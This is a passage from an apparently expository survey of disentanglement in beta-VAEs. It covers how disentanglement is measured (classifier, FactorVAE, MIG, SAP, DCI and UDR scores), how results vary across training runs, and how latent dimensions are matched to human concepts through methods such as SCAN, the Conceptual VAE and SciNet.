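Ordinary flows do not separate factors, even though their training objective contains the same penalty on total correlation as the VAE's. Simon and colleagues conclude that to separate factors, a VAE needs both the prior, which encourages independence over the whole dataset, and the diagonal posterior, which encourages orthogonal effects around each image.

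Whether the theorem applies to a β-VAE depends on the decoder as well as the distribution of the latent dimensions. The theorem allows at most one Gaussian factor when the factors are independent, and every dimension of the β-VAE's prior is Gaussian. But the theorem also allows each factor to be stretched separately, so a Gaussian factor can be replaced by its percentile, which is uniform, and the columns stay orthogonal.

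The hard case is two Gaussian factors with linear, orthogonal and equally strong effects. The data then form a round Gaussian cloud, which has no preferred axes, and expressing the factors as percentiles does not change the cloud. A separate condition seems to exclude this relabelled version, because it requires the mapping to extend smoothly to the ends of each factor's percentile range, and a Gaussian cloud is unbounded. In the linear example with variances 9 and 1, both factors are also Gaussian, but the unequal variances single out one set of axes. A Gaussian prior therefore leaves the axes undetermined only in special cases.

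A more serious difficulty is that a β-VAE trades orthogonality against everything else in the loss rather than enforcing it. The argument for orthogonality also assumes that the noise is small, but a large β increases the noise. Finally, the theorem needs a smooth, invertible mapping, so it does not cover a discrete factor such as shape.

The definition can also disagree with what people would call a concept. For example, if a blurred ellipse twice as long as it is wide is tilted at 45 degrees, shifting it horizontally and shifting it vertically produce overlapping pixel changes, whose cosine is 0.6 in absolute value. The movements with orthogonal effects are those along the ellipse and across it. The overlap averages out over all tilts, but the definition requires orthogonality at every point, so horizontal and vertical position do not strictly qualify as concepts. The altered images of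 Zietlow and colleagues pose the same problem. If the alteration made the factors' effects overlap, the old factors would no longer be concepts under the definition, although a person would still see the same walls and objects.

Orthogonality also depends on how one measures differences between images. Two changes that are orthogonal under squared pixel error may overlap under a measure closer to human perception. In the Riemannian version of ICA that Cunningham proposes, the user supplies a distance measure along with the data's distribution, and the factors depend on both.

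## How disentanglement is measured and how reliably beta-VAEs achieve it

Comparing training methods by eye requires inspecting traversals from many starting images for every training run, which Kim and Mnih consider too slow and too subjective. Researchers instead compute scores on datasets with known factors. All the common scores are high for a code that gives each factor its own latent dimension, but they differ widely for imperfect codes.

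### The 2017 classifier score

Higgins and colleagues tested whether holding one factor fixed leaves a recognisable trace in the code:

1. Pick a factor at random, such as size.
2. Generate two images of the same size, with every other factor drawn afresh for each.
3. Encode both images and take the absolute difference between their means in each latent dimension.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a batch of pairs and average the differences. This gives one vector, with an entry for each dimension.
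5. Train a linear classifier to name the shared factor from such vectors. Its accuracy on new vectors is the score.

If one dimension encodes size and nothing else, its entry is zero whenever the pairs share their size, and the classifier's task is easy. On dSprites the classifier chose between horizontal position, vertical position, size and rotation, so guessing would score 25%. Shape was not among the options. The results were:

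| Code | Score |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100% |
| DC-IGN | 99.3% |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.23% |
| PCA, ten components | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.58% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% |
| ICA | 42.03% |

The β-VAE matched DC-IGN even though DC-IGN is semi-supervised, with certain dimensions reserved for factors its designers already know about. It clearly beat InfoGAN, an unsupervised image generator whose training makes some of its random inputs recoverable from the images.

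Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model, ran the classifier three times on each copy, and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to remove runs that had diverged. The 99.23% therefore describes only the better half of the scores, and the table does not show how often a β-VAE does this well.

### Why PCA beats the ordinary VAE

A second test by Higgins and colleagues helps to explain why principal component analysis (PCA), though it is a linear method, beat the ordinary VAE, a neural network, by 23 points. They trained linear classifiers to read the actual value of each factor from the codes. For position, which has 32 values in each direction, the classifiers were right about 60% of the time with PCA, 51% with the β-VAE, 18% with the ordinary VAE and 16% with an untrained VAE.

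PCA does well on position, presumably because moving a shape changes more pixels than changing any other factor in dSprites, so the largest components mostly follow position. This raises its 2017 score considerably, because two of the four factors are positions. If a code reveals only position, the classifier can recognise both position factors and guess between size and rotation, which gives 75% accuracy.

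The ordinary VAE must also store position to redraw the shape in the right place. But Higgins and colleagues found that all but one of its dimensions encoded at least two factors, and a linear classifier could hardly recover position from them. So PCA's 84.9% is weak evidence of disentanglement, and the ordinary VAE's 61.58% does not mean it had lost the information.

### The flaw that Kim and Mnih found

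Kim and Mnih showed that a code can get a perfect score on the 2017 metric while missing one factor completely. They trained a β-VAE on dSprites that scored 100% even though it ignored rotation and used three dimensions, for horizontal position, vertical position and size.

Suppose each of the three dimensions has a standard Gaussian distribution. Two random images then differ by 1.13 on average in each dimension. If the pairs share their size or one of the two positions, the entry for that factor drops to zero. If they share their rotation, all three entries stay near 1.13. The classifier can therefore identify rotation by outputting "rotation" whenever no entry is near zero.

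Their replacement, usually called the FactorVAE score, also holds one factor fixed and varies the rest. It divides each dimension by its standard deviation over the whole dataset and records only which dimension varies least across the batch. A majority vote then assigns each dimension to the factor that was most often fixed when that dimension varied least. In the example with three dimensions, when rotation is fixed, the dimension that varies least by chance is one that encodes another factor, and the vote assigns it to that factor. The vote therefore misidentifies rotation every time, and the code scores 75%.

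On dSprites, β-VAEs with β = 4 averaged about 0.73 on this score, and the best setting of FactorVAE averaged 0.82 with a similar reconstruction error. Both methods recovered position and size but did less well on rotation and shape. The rank correlation between the old score and the new one was only 0.44.

Neither score detects a partial rotation of the code. If a code for two independent Gaussian factors, size and hue, is rotated by 30 degrees, raising its first dimension by 1 changes size by 0.87 and hue by 0.5, so a traversal of that dimension mixes the two. The difference in the first dimension is always 0.58 times the difference in the second for pairs that share their size, and 1.73 times for pairs that share their hue. A classifier that checks which difference is larger is therefore never wrong, and the FactorVAE score is also 100%. The two cases become indistinguishable only at 45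 degrees.

### MIG, SAP and DCI

Three other scores are computed from a table of how strongly each latent dimension relates to each factor. They differ in how they measure that strength and how they reduce the table to one number.

**MIG**, the mutual information gap of Chen and colleagues, fills the table with mutual information. For each factor $f_k$ it takes the difference between the two most informative dimensions and divides by the factor's entropy $H(f_k)$, which is $\ln n$ for $n$ equally likely values. The score is the average over all K factors:

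$$\text{MIG}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{I(z_{j_k};f_k)-\max_{j\neq j_k}I(z_j;f_k)}{H(f_k)},$$

where $j_k$ is the most informative dimension for factor $k$. Here is an invented code with two factors and three dimensions, in nats:

| Factor | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (10 values) | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Size (6 values) | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.79 |

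For hue the gap is 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9, and 1.9/2.30 is 0.83. For size it is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, and 0.3/1.79 is 0.17. The MIG is the average, 0.50. Size lowers the average because two dimensions carry nearly equal amounts of information about size.

MIG penalizes rotation much more than the two classifier scores do. In the code rotated by 30 degrees, one dimension carries 0.69 nats of information about size and the other carries 0.14. With the factors divided into the usual 20 bins, the MIG is only about 0.2. This is one reason β-VAEs can score 99% on the 2017 measure but average below 0.3 on MIG for the same dataset.

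**SAP**, the separated attribute predictability score, comes from the same work as DIP-VAE. It fills the table with how well each dimension predicts each factor on its own, then averages the gap between the best two dimensions across all factors. If the best dimension predicts size with 70% accuracy and the next best with 50%, the gap for size is 0.2.

**DCI**, by Eastwood and Williams, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which it scores separately. One trains a model, such as a set of decision trees, to predict each factor from the whole code, and fills the table with the importance $R_{kj}$ of dimension $j$ for factor $k$. For the disentanglement score, one turns each dimension's importances into shares $p_{kj}$ that sum to 1 and computes

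$$D_j=1+\sum_{k}p_{kj}\log_K p_{kj}.$$

$D_j$ is 1 if dimension $j$ matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The disentanglement score is the average of $D_j$, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor's importances across the dimensions, and informativeness measures how well the model predicts the factors.

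Using the mutual information in the invented table as the importances gives a DCI disentanglement score of 0.65. In a second code, the first dimension stores both a rough hue (1.6 nats) and a rough size (1.1 nats), and all the other entries are 0.1. For example, the dimension could have 15 levels, one for each combination of five hue ranges and three size ranges. The MIG rises to 0.60 because each factor has one clearly best dimension, but the disentanglement score falls to 0.02.

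*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) explains that MIG and SAP penalise a factor that is spread over several dimensions, but not a dimension that encodes several factors. DCI disentanglement does the opposite, so it is the more relevant score for someone who wants to read each dimension as one concept.

The scores usually agree better than the invented codes suggest, because trained VAEs seldom put several factors cleanly into a single dimension. MIG and DCI disentanglement correlated strongly on dSprites and mildly on some other datasets. Individual models can still rank in opposite orders on the two metrics. Two models trained on Shapes3D looked about equally disentangled in their traversals, but one had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI score of 0.77, while the other had a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI score of 0.94.

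The results also depend on how the table is filled in. For one model, object colour and object size appeared to be the most entangled pair when the entries were tree importances, but viewing angle and wall colour did when the entries were mutual information. Locatello and colleagues recommend condensing the table as DCI does, ideally for both kinds of entry.

### Twelve thousand models

The larger problem for users is that scores vary a lot between runs. Kim and Mnih found that their best β-VAE and FactorVAE models both scored 1.00 on Shapes3D, but across many seeds both methods separated shape from size poorly.

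Locatello and colleagues measured this variation systematically in their study of more than 12,000 models, which also compared the correlations of means and samples. The β-VAEs had β between 1 and 16. Every model had the same convolutional architecture, optimiser and number of training steps, so on each dataset only the method, its regularisation strength and the seed varied.

Locatello and colleagues then used regression to predict each score on each dataset. On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance in scores, and the method and setting together explained 59%. They attribute the other 41% to the random seed. A good run with a bad setting often scored higher than a bad run with a good setting, and no method was consistently the best.

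The figures behind these averages differ widely. Method and setting together explained 88% of the variance in MIG on SmallNORB, 72% on dSprites and 29% on dSprites with a noisy background. The split also depends on which settings the study included, since a wider range would have raised the share that settings explain. Errors in computing the scores probably account for little of the seed's share, because the 2020 study found that recomputing the scores with 10,000 images gave much the same ranking of models. With 100 images the rankings were noticeably less stable, which matters to anyone with only a few labels.

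### Choosing a model without labels

Variation between runs would be only a nuisance if users could tell the good runs from the bad ones. The scores above all require the true factors, which are unavailable in the intended use of a β-VAE, so Locatello and colleagues looked for substitutes that don't require them.

None of the label-free quantities tested (reconstruction error, KL divergence, evidence lower bound and total correlation) tracked the disentanglement scores consistently across datasets. The tests also yielded no rule of thumb for choosing the regularization strength, as the best value for each method varied with the dataset and the score.

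The remaining option was to choose a method and setting on a labelled dataset and reuse them elsewhere. To test this, they drew a dataset, a score and a seed at random and picked the method and setting that did best. They then took a model with the same method and setting but a newly drawn seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. Over 10,000 trials, the transferred choice won or tied this often:

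| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Choosing at random would give about 50%. The 80.7% applies only when the dataset is already labeled, and even then the chosen setting loses to a random model about one time in five. Changing the score lowers the success rate almost as much as changing the dataset, so a setting tuned for one definition of disentanglement is a poor guide to another. The 2020 study, which added a dataset and brought the total to over 14,000 models, found nearly the same figures (81.9%, 59.6% and 52.7%, compared with 80.7%, 59.3% and 54.9%).

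Settings transferred consistently only between dSprites and its coloured version. This is not much use in practice, because the labelled dataset and the new one are unlikely to be so similar. Users also cannot tell from a transferred setting which seeds have turned out well.

### Whether a higher score helps later learning

A common argument for disentangled codes is that later tasks should need fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the factors from each model's code. They measured efficiency as the accuracy with 100 labelled examples divided by the accuracy with 10,000. For example, a classifier that is right 45% of the time with 100 examples and 90% of the time with 10,000 has an efficiency of 0.5.

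Models with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. The clearest exception was Shapes3D with decision trees, where models with higher MIG or DCI scores tended to be more efficient. Higher-scoring models allowed higher accuracy on the dSprites variants and, to some degree, on Shapes3D, but this may be because the scores partly measure how much information the code contains.

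A useless code can look efficient on this measure, because its accuracy is equally low with 100 and with 10,000 examples. Locatello and colleagues attribute the high efficiency of some controlled-capacity models to this. They also urge caution about the negative result as a whole. Few of their models were well disentangled, and they did not test other possible benefits, such as interpretability or fairness. All the datasets had independent, evenly distributed factors, and most of the images were synthetic.

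The task also gave disentanglement little chance to help, because predicting every factor from the whole code doesn't require the factors to be in separate dimensions. In the 2020 study, Locatello and colleagues point to tasks that do depend on how the code arranges information. They cite work by van Steenkiste and colleagues on abstract visual reasoning as compelling evidence that disentangled codes can reduce the number of examples needed.

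### Agreement between seeds

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to select models without labels. It builds on the argument of Rolínek and colleagues that the diagonal posterior pulls the latent axes towards particular directions in the data. If so, successful runs should all find the same axes, apart from their order and sign. Failed runs should differ from one another, because nothing makes them fail in the same way.

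Their procedure, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), has four steps:

1. Train several models with different seeds for every setting.
2. For each model, draw a number of others with the same setting.
3. Compare the model with each of these, dimension by dimension, and compute a similarity score.
4. Take the median of the similarity scores as the model's UDR.

For step 3, let $R_{ab}$ be the absolute similarity between dimension $a$ of model $i$ and dimension $b$ of model $j$ over the same images. The similarity can be a rank correlation, but weights from a sparse linear regression worked slightly better. The score is

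$$\text{UDR}_{ij}=\frac{1}{d_i+d_j}\left[\sum_b\frac{\max_a R_{ab}^2}{\sum_a R_{ab}}+\sum_a\frac{\max_b R_{ab}^2}{\sum_b R_{ab}}\right],$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ count the dimensions whose KL divergence exceeds 0.01 nats, and the outer sums run over those dimensions only. Two identical codes with two dimensions each score 1. If one of them is rotated by 45 degrees and $R$ holds plain correlations, every entry is 0.71 and the score falls to 0.35.

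Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models, spanning six methods with six settings each, 50 seeds and three datasets. On dSprites and Shapes3D, they report that UDR ranked the settings much as the supervised scores did and was about as good at picking out disentangled models. On a dataset of 3D cars without full labels, traversals looked clean for a top-ranked β-VAE but not for a bottom-ranked one. The ranking also correlated with performance on a fairness task and a reinforcement-learning task, and it did better than the supervised scores on the fairness task.

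This answers the claim that nobody can identify good models without labels, at least for datasets like these. But it takes a lot of compute. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) reports that a comparison usually uses between 5 and 50 models, all trained with the same setting.

UDR's underlying assumption is weak because agreement between runs shows that training is repeatable, not that the codes are disentangled. When size and hue have overlapping effects on the pixels, the diagonal posterior can favour latents that encode their sum and difference. Every seed might then learn those two mixtures and receive a high UDR. Zietlow and colleagues found some evidence that failed runs can resemble each other, since their low-scoring Shapes3D runs tended to mix wall hue and orientation in the same way. Duan and colleagues limit their claim to "non-adversarial" datasets, but a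 user without labels cannot easily check whether a dataset qualifies.

UDR does have one advantage over the supervised scores, which is that it depends only on agreement between seeds and not on a single correct list of factors. Duan and colleagues point out that there may be several correct lists. For example, a model could describe colour by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. If the labels use one scheme and the model learns the other, the supervised score is lower, although both schemes describe the colours equally well.

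### Where the β-VAE stands now

Recent comparisons are much smaller than the 2019 study but support a similar conclusion. In experiments by Zietlow and colleagues (2021) and by Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues (2025), the β-VAE's MIG on dSprites was within 0.04 of that of the best VAE trained on unordered images. The β-VAE's own MIG differed by more than 0.04 between the two sets of experiments.

In both, the ranking of the methods also changed with the dataset. The β-VAE therefore remains a competitive baseline among unsupervised VAEs, but its MIG of 0.3 or less on dSprites, a dataset built to test disentanglement, is far below the score for one factor per dimension.

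## How latent dimensions are matched to human concepts

Training a β-VAE produces latent dimensions that are numbered but not named. Someone has to work out afterwards which concept each dimension encodes, for example that dimension 7 tracks an object's size. These matches may not carry over to another training run, where size may be in dimension 2.

### Why the numbering changes between runs

The standard Gaussian prior treats every dimension alike. Swapping dimensions 3 and 5 in the encoder's output, along with the matching weights in the decoder's first layer, leaves the reconstructions and the KL divergence unchanged. So does reversing the sign of a dimension and its decoder weights. Ten active dimensions therefore allow 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent versions of the same code, and the randomness of training determines which one a run produces. Schreiber, Berry and Ahmed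 (2026) explain in *Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* that a feature stored in dimension 3 in one run can appear in dimension 5 in another, which makes experiments hard to compare.

This ambiguity is less harmful than the rotations in the impossibility theorem. Relabelling doesn't change what each dimension encodes, so a user can undo it by matching the dimensions. Sorting them by average KL divergence is a quick first attempt, but it fails for factors that carry nearly equal amounts of information, such as horizontal and vertical position in dSprites.

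Schreiber and colleagues try to prevent the problem during training, using an autoencoder that is not a VAE. Its decoder has to rebuild the input from the first dimension alone, then from the first two, and so on, and the loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors. The first dimension must therefore hold whatever improves reconstruction most, so the dimensions should come out in the same order in every run.

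### Names from traversals

Researchers usually name a dimension by looking at a latent traversal and describing what changes. In *SCAN*, Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues (2017) did this for a β-VAE with β = 53 and 32 latent dimensions, trained on pictures of a room from DeepMind Lab, a 3D game environment. Each room contained a hat, an ice lolly or a suitcase, and the colours of the object, wall and floor varied. For each of these three colours, the traversals showed one dimension for hue and another for brightness.

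The β-VAE separated the colours well only after Higgins and colleagues converted the images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness. When hue changes gradually, the red, green and blue values change very unevenly, and they believe that a β-VAE needs a factor to change the pixel values smoothly in order to separate it. The name "wall hue" therefore fits partly because the experimenters had made hue a separate value in the input.

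### Matching dimensions to labels

A traversal suggests a name but does not measure how well the name fits. With labels, one can measure the fit.

Suppose someone has labelled twelve photographs of apples as ripe or unripe, red or green, and large or small. Four apples are ripe and red, four are unripe and green, two are ripe and green, and two are unripe and red. Half of each group are large. Dimension 1 of the code is 1 for large apples and −1 for small ones. Dimension 2 is 1 for the ripe red apples, −1 for the unripe green ones and 0 for the other four. Counting each label as 1 or −1 gives these correlations:

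| | Large | Ripe | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Dimension 2 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Dimension 1 is easy to name, but dimension 2 fits "ripe" and "red" equally well. The two labels also tie on mutual information. Dimension 2 shows whether an apple is ripe in eight of the twelve cases and provides no information in the other four, so it provides 0.46 of the 0.69 nats needed to determine ripeness. The same is true for redness. A program that gives each dimension its best label would choose between "ripe" and "red" by the order of the columns.

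Dimension 2 is 0 for all four apples whose labels disagree, so it follows the average of the ripeness and redness labels, and neither name is right. If it were 1 for the ripe green apples and −1 for the unripe red ones, its correlation would be 1 with ripeness and 0.33 with redness, and "ripe" would be the better name. If the collection had no such apples, both correlations would be 1, and no statistic could show which name was better. Choosing between them would require an apple whose labels disagree, such as a ripe green one.

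Correlation also misses non-monotonic relations. If a dimension follows size, for example, the label "medium-sized" applies only in the middle of the range, so the correlation is about zero even though the dimension completely determines the label. Mutual information would detect the match. With either measure, it is best to remove the inactive dimensions first, because their means can be faint copies of the active dimensions' means.

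### Reading labels out of the whole code

A readout is a small model that predicts a label from all the latent dimensions together. For the apples, the best readout predicts ripeness correctly in eight cases and is at chance in the other four, so its average accuracy is 83%. High accuracy shows that the code contains the label, but not that a single dimension holds it. For example, a linear readout can recover size perfectly from a code that stores the sum and the difference of size and hue. Naming dimensions this way therefore requires checking which ones the readout relies on.

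*Is Disentanglement all you need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) compares VAEs with methods that learn concepts from labels, using a readout built from decision trees. One such method, the concept bottleneck model, predicts labelled concepts from the image and then solves its task using only those predictions. Another, CME, extracts concepts from the hidden layers of a network that has already learned the task. The main experiments used a weakly supervised VAE, which trains on pairs of images that differ in only a few concepts, rather than a plain β-VAE. The images came from dSprites and Shapes3D.

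Both the bottleneck model and the weakly supervised VAE needed annotations for almost 40% of the training images to predict the concepts with an average accuracy above 60%. The bottleneck model made better use of its labels, as expected, since it trains on them directly. CME worked with only 500 labelled images, about 1% of the annotations, but it was less accurate on concepts that the task depended on less.

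The comparison also shows a weakness specific to the VAE. Kazhdan and colleagues call a concept "loud" if it changes the pixels a lot. When horizontal and vertical position were much louder than the other three concepts, the VAE learned those three considerably worse, while the bottleneck model was much less affected. This agrees with the order in which factors enter the code as its capacity grows, and it means the code can miss a concept that matters a lot to people. The loudness of a colour concept depends on the colours in the dataset, which Kazhdan and colleagues see as a risk to fairness.

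They also argue that labels usually describe concepts rather than generative factors, because the person labelling an image records what they perceive and does not know how the image was generated. In dSprites and Shapes3D, the concepts and generative factors are the same, so the experiments could not show what happens when they differ.

### Words that fix some dimensions and leave others free

Naming one dimension at a time does not suit a word like "apple", which implies a colour, a size and a shape but leaves the lighting and the position open. Higgins and colleagues designed SCAN, the Symbol-Concept Association Network, for such words. They define a concept as a set of distributions over some of the latent dimensions,

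$$C=\{(k,\,p_k(z_k)) : k\in S\},$$

where S lists the dimensions that matter to the concept. Every other dimension keeps the standard Gaussian prior. To imagine an apple, one draws colour, size and shape from the concept's own distributions and everything else from the prior, then runs the decoder.

SCAN starts from a β-VAE already trained on images without labels. A second, smaller VAE takes a symbol $y$, such as "white, suitcase", and encodes it as a Gaussian over a latent space with the same dimensions as the image code. For a symbol paired with an example image $x$, the loss is

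$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{q(z_y|y)}[\log p(y|z_y)]+\beta D_{KL}(q(z_y|y)\,\|\,p(z_y))+\lambda D_{KL}(q(z_x|x)\,\|\,q(z_y|y)).$$

The first two terms are an ordinary β-VAE loss for the symbols. The third term pulls the Gaussian for the word towards the codes of its example images. In the experiments, β was 1 in this loss and λ was 10.

Because of the third term, a word fixes some dimensions and not others. Suppose the image encoder's noise has a variance of 0.01 in every dimension. Suppose also that, across the pictures of apples, the means in the lighting dimension are centred on 0 with a variance of 0.99, and the means in the colour dimension are all the same. The third term, averaged over the pictures, is smallest when the word's Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the pictures' pooled codes. Its variance is therefore 0.99 + 0.01 = 1 for lighting, which matches the prior, and 0.01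 for colour.

If the two distributions in the third term were swapped, the best variance would be 0.01 in both dimensions, and every imagined apple would have the same lighting. Higgins and colleagues also trained this version. Its images matched new symbols about as accurately as SCAN's (0.81 against 0.79) but varied much less in the attributes that the symbol did not specify.

The weight λ has to be large compared with β. With β = 1 and λ = 10, the prior term only widens the variance for colour from 0.01 to 0.011. With the two weights exchanged, the variance would be at least 0.9, and the word would fix almost nothing. (These figures leave out the first term, which favours narrower Gaussians.)

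In one experiment, Higgins and colleagues taught SCAN the phrase "cyan wall" with three sets of five images, each set more varied than the last. The number of dimensions with a narrow Gaussian fell from six to four to two. The remaining two encoded the wall's hue and brightness, so even this simple phrase did not correspond to a single dimension.

### Combining concepts

Because a concept is a set, one can combine concepts with set operations:

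- **AND** takes everything that either concept specifies. "Blue" AND "small" gives small blue things.
- **IN COMMON** keeps what both specify. "Blueberry" IN COMMON "bluebell" gives "blue".
- **IGNORE** removes what the second concept specifies. "Blue suitcase" IGNORE "suitcase" gives blue objects of any kind.

A small network learns these operations from examples. For each dimension, it takes the mean and standard deviation of both concepts and returns a combined mean and standard deviation. Ten instructions for each operation, with 20 images each, were enough to train it. Its accuracy on new combinations was 0.79, compared with 0.54 for averaging the Gaussians.

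### How much the words depend on β

Higgins and colleagues trained SCAN on 133 symbols with ten images each, then had it generate images for those symbols and for 50 new ones. A separate classifier checked whether each image had the attributes that the symbol named, counting a colour as right if it was among the classifier's top three guesses. They repeated this with image codes from β-VAEs trained at different values of β:

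| β of the image code | Accuracy, training symbols | Accuracy, new symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 53 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

This is some of the better evidence that a large β can make a code more useful, though the table gives only one figure per setting and so doesn't show how much training runs differ. A large β helps because the Gaussian for a word has independent dimensions, so it can only mark each dimension as fixed or free. If each dimension of the code mixes hue and size, every dimension varies among the examples of "red", and SCAN treats them all as irrelevant.

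On CelebA, Higgins and colleagues used all 40 of the dataset's attributes as words, including some, such as "wearing necktie", that no longer matched anything in the cropped pictures. The Gaussian for a word with no visible counterpart should not be narrow in any dimension, so its KL divergence from the prior is a simple check on whether the code supports the word. A word can pass this check and still be misleading. For example, SCAN learned to associate "attractive" with young white women and less with men, especially older men with darker skin. The Gaussian for a word reflects how the people who labelled the data used it, which may differ from how a later user understands it.

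### Concepts as regions of a dimension

A latent dimension could plausibly be named "colour", while "red" would name only part of it. *The Conceptual VAE* (Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues, 2022) builds this distinction into its model. It follows the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who describes concepts as convex regions of a geometric space, meaning that everything between any two points in a region also belongs to it. The model represents each concept as a Gaussian, so its regions have soft edges.

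Their images show simple coloured shapes, each with four labels, for example "green, medium, triangle, bottom". Colour, size, shape and position each have their own latent dimension, which the designers assign in advance. Each label $c_d$ has a Gaussian on its dimension $d$ with a learned mean and variance, and these Gaussians replace the standard prior:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]+\sum_d D_{KL}(q(z_d|x)\,\|\,p(z_d|c_d)).$$

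For a green triangle, the loss compares the encoder's output in the colour dimension with the Gaussian for "green" rather than with a Gaussian centred on zero. The encoder's outputs and the concepts' Gaussians move towards each other during training. Concepts that lie far apart are easier to match, so the labels separate along the dimension.

The trained model can also label the attributes of a new image by choosing the concept with the smallest KL divergence. Suppose "red" has mean −1 and "orange" has mean −0.4, both with variance 0.04, and the encoder gives an image a mean of −0.8 and a variance of 0.01 in the colour dimension. The KL divergence is 0.82 nats for "red" and 2.32 for "orange", so the model labels the image "red".

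Shaikh and colleagues report that when every image has all four labels, the learned Gaussians represent the colour spectrum faithfully. An extended version of the model can learn from a single label per image. The researchers use the naming task only to check that the learned concepts are usable, and acknowledge that it would be trivial for an ordinary image classifier. The model cannot yet handle overlapping labels such as "red" and "dark red". The study also doesn't address whether a β-VAE would find such dimensions without labels, because the labels determine what each dimension represents.

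### Concepts that images alone do not suggest

Some concepts have no consistent appearance. In *Generative Models of Visually Grounded Imagination*, Vedantam, Fischer and colleagues (2017) give the example of whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. They report that a latent space learned from images alone, as in SCAN, can give poor results for attributes like this one. A 3 looks more like an 8 than like a 1, so a code that places similar images together will mix odd and even digits, and raising β does not encourage it to separate them. Vedantam and colleagues compare this to the difference between principal component analysis, which captures variation in the data, and linear discriminant analysis, which captures differences between labelled classes.

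In their own model, the labels help shape the latent space from the start. Each attribute in a description contributes a Gaussian, and the model multiplies these Gaussians together with the prior, which adds their precisions (inverse variances). If "small" contributes a precision of 24 in some dimension and the prior contributes 1, the variance there falls from 1 to 0.04. In dimensions where no attribute contributes, the variance stays at 1. As in SCAN, a vaguer description gives a wider region.

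Vedantam and colleagues tested this on images of digits that varied in class, size, orientation and location. When a description specified all four attributes, the generated images matched about 82% of the attributes for familiar combinations and 76% for new ones. This approach requires labelled images to learn the latent space, whereas SCAN needs labels only to attach words to it.

They also objected that SCAN cannot interpret an unseen combination of attributes unless someone teaches it with images. This objection seems too strong, at least for symbols that list their attributes, since SCAN reached an accuracy of 0.79 on symbols it had never seen.

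Another problem is how general a name should be. Given one picture of a 7 in the top left corner and another of a 7 in the bottom right, a person would say "7" without mentioning location. In one of their methods, Vedantam and colleagues pool the codes of all the pictures and pick the description whose Gaussian is closest to the pool in KL divergence. The pooled codes vary widely in location, so a description that specifies a location fits them badly.

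### Matching dimensions to physical quantities

The labels can also be physical quantities. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020) introduces a network called SciNet. Its encoder compresses observations of a physical system into a code, and its decoder uses the code to answer a question about the system. The researchers trained SciNet with methods from disentangling VAEs to keep the code small and its dimensions independent.

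In one test, SciNet received the positions of a damped pendulum over time and had to predict later ones. It stored the frequency and the damping factor in separate latent dimensions and left the unneeded dimension at zero. To match latent dimensions to concepts like these, researchers guess which parameters describe the system and compare their values with the latent values over many examples. If the guess is right, a simple formula connects the two.

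The number of dimensions a task needs is informative even without a guess about which concepts they match. With simulated measurements of a quantum system, the prediction error dropped when the code reached two dimensions for one quantum bit and six dimensions for two quantum bits, which matches the number of parameters that quantum theory gives for the states in the experiment.

In the best-known result, Iten and colleagues gave SciNet the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and trained it to predict them for the following weeks. They allowed the latent code to change only by a fixed amount at each step. The two latent dimensions were linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, although the data contained no such angles.

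The fixed-step rule explains why SciNet stored combinations of the angles instead of the angles themselves. On the simulation's circular orbits, Earth advances by about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars by about 3.7. The sum of their angles therefore advances by about 10.6 degrees a week, and any other fixed combination also changes at a constant rate. SciNet's code was equivalent to the heliocentric one, but a person had to recognise the equivalence, which was possible because the heliocentric angles were already known. Iten and colleagues say that extracting insight from entirely new representations remains difficult, and that their results assume uncorrelated parameters in the training data.

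### Describing dimensions without labels

Much real data has no list of factors to compare the dimensions with. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) instead describes each dimension by the input features associated with it. This suits tables best because each column already has a name.

The paper's first method measures how strongly each latent dimension affects each output feature. For every row of the data, it traverses each dimension over a grid of values and records the variance of every output feature. Averaging these variances over the rows gives a table of dimensions against features. For small steps, each entry is roughly the squared slope of the feature along the dimension, multiplied by the variance of the grid. If the grid has variance 0.5 and one unit of the dimension changes a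 wine's alcohol content by 2 and its pH by 0.1, on standardised scales, the entries are 2 and 0.005. Squaring makes the main features stand out but removes the sign of the slope, so the table cannot show that one feature rises as another falls.

The second method, block-sparse regression, does not use the decoder. It predicts the mean of each latent dimension from the input features with a linear model, and splits each coefficient into two parts, D and B, with different penalties:

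$$\lambda_D\sum_j\sum_k|D_{kj}|+\lambda_B\sum_j\max_k|B_{kj}|,$$

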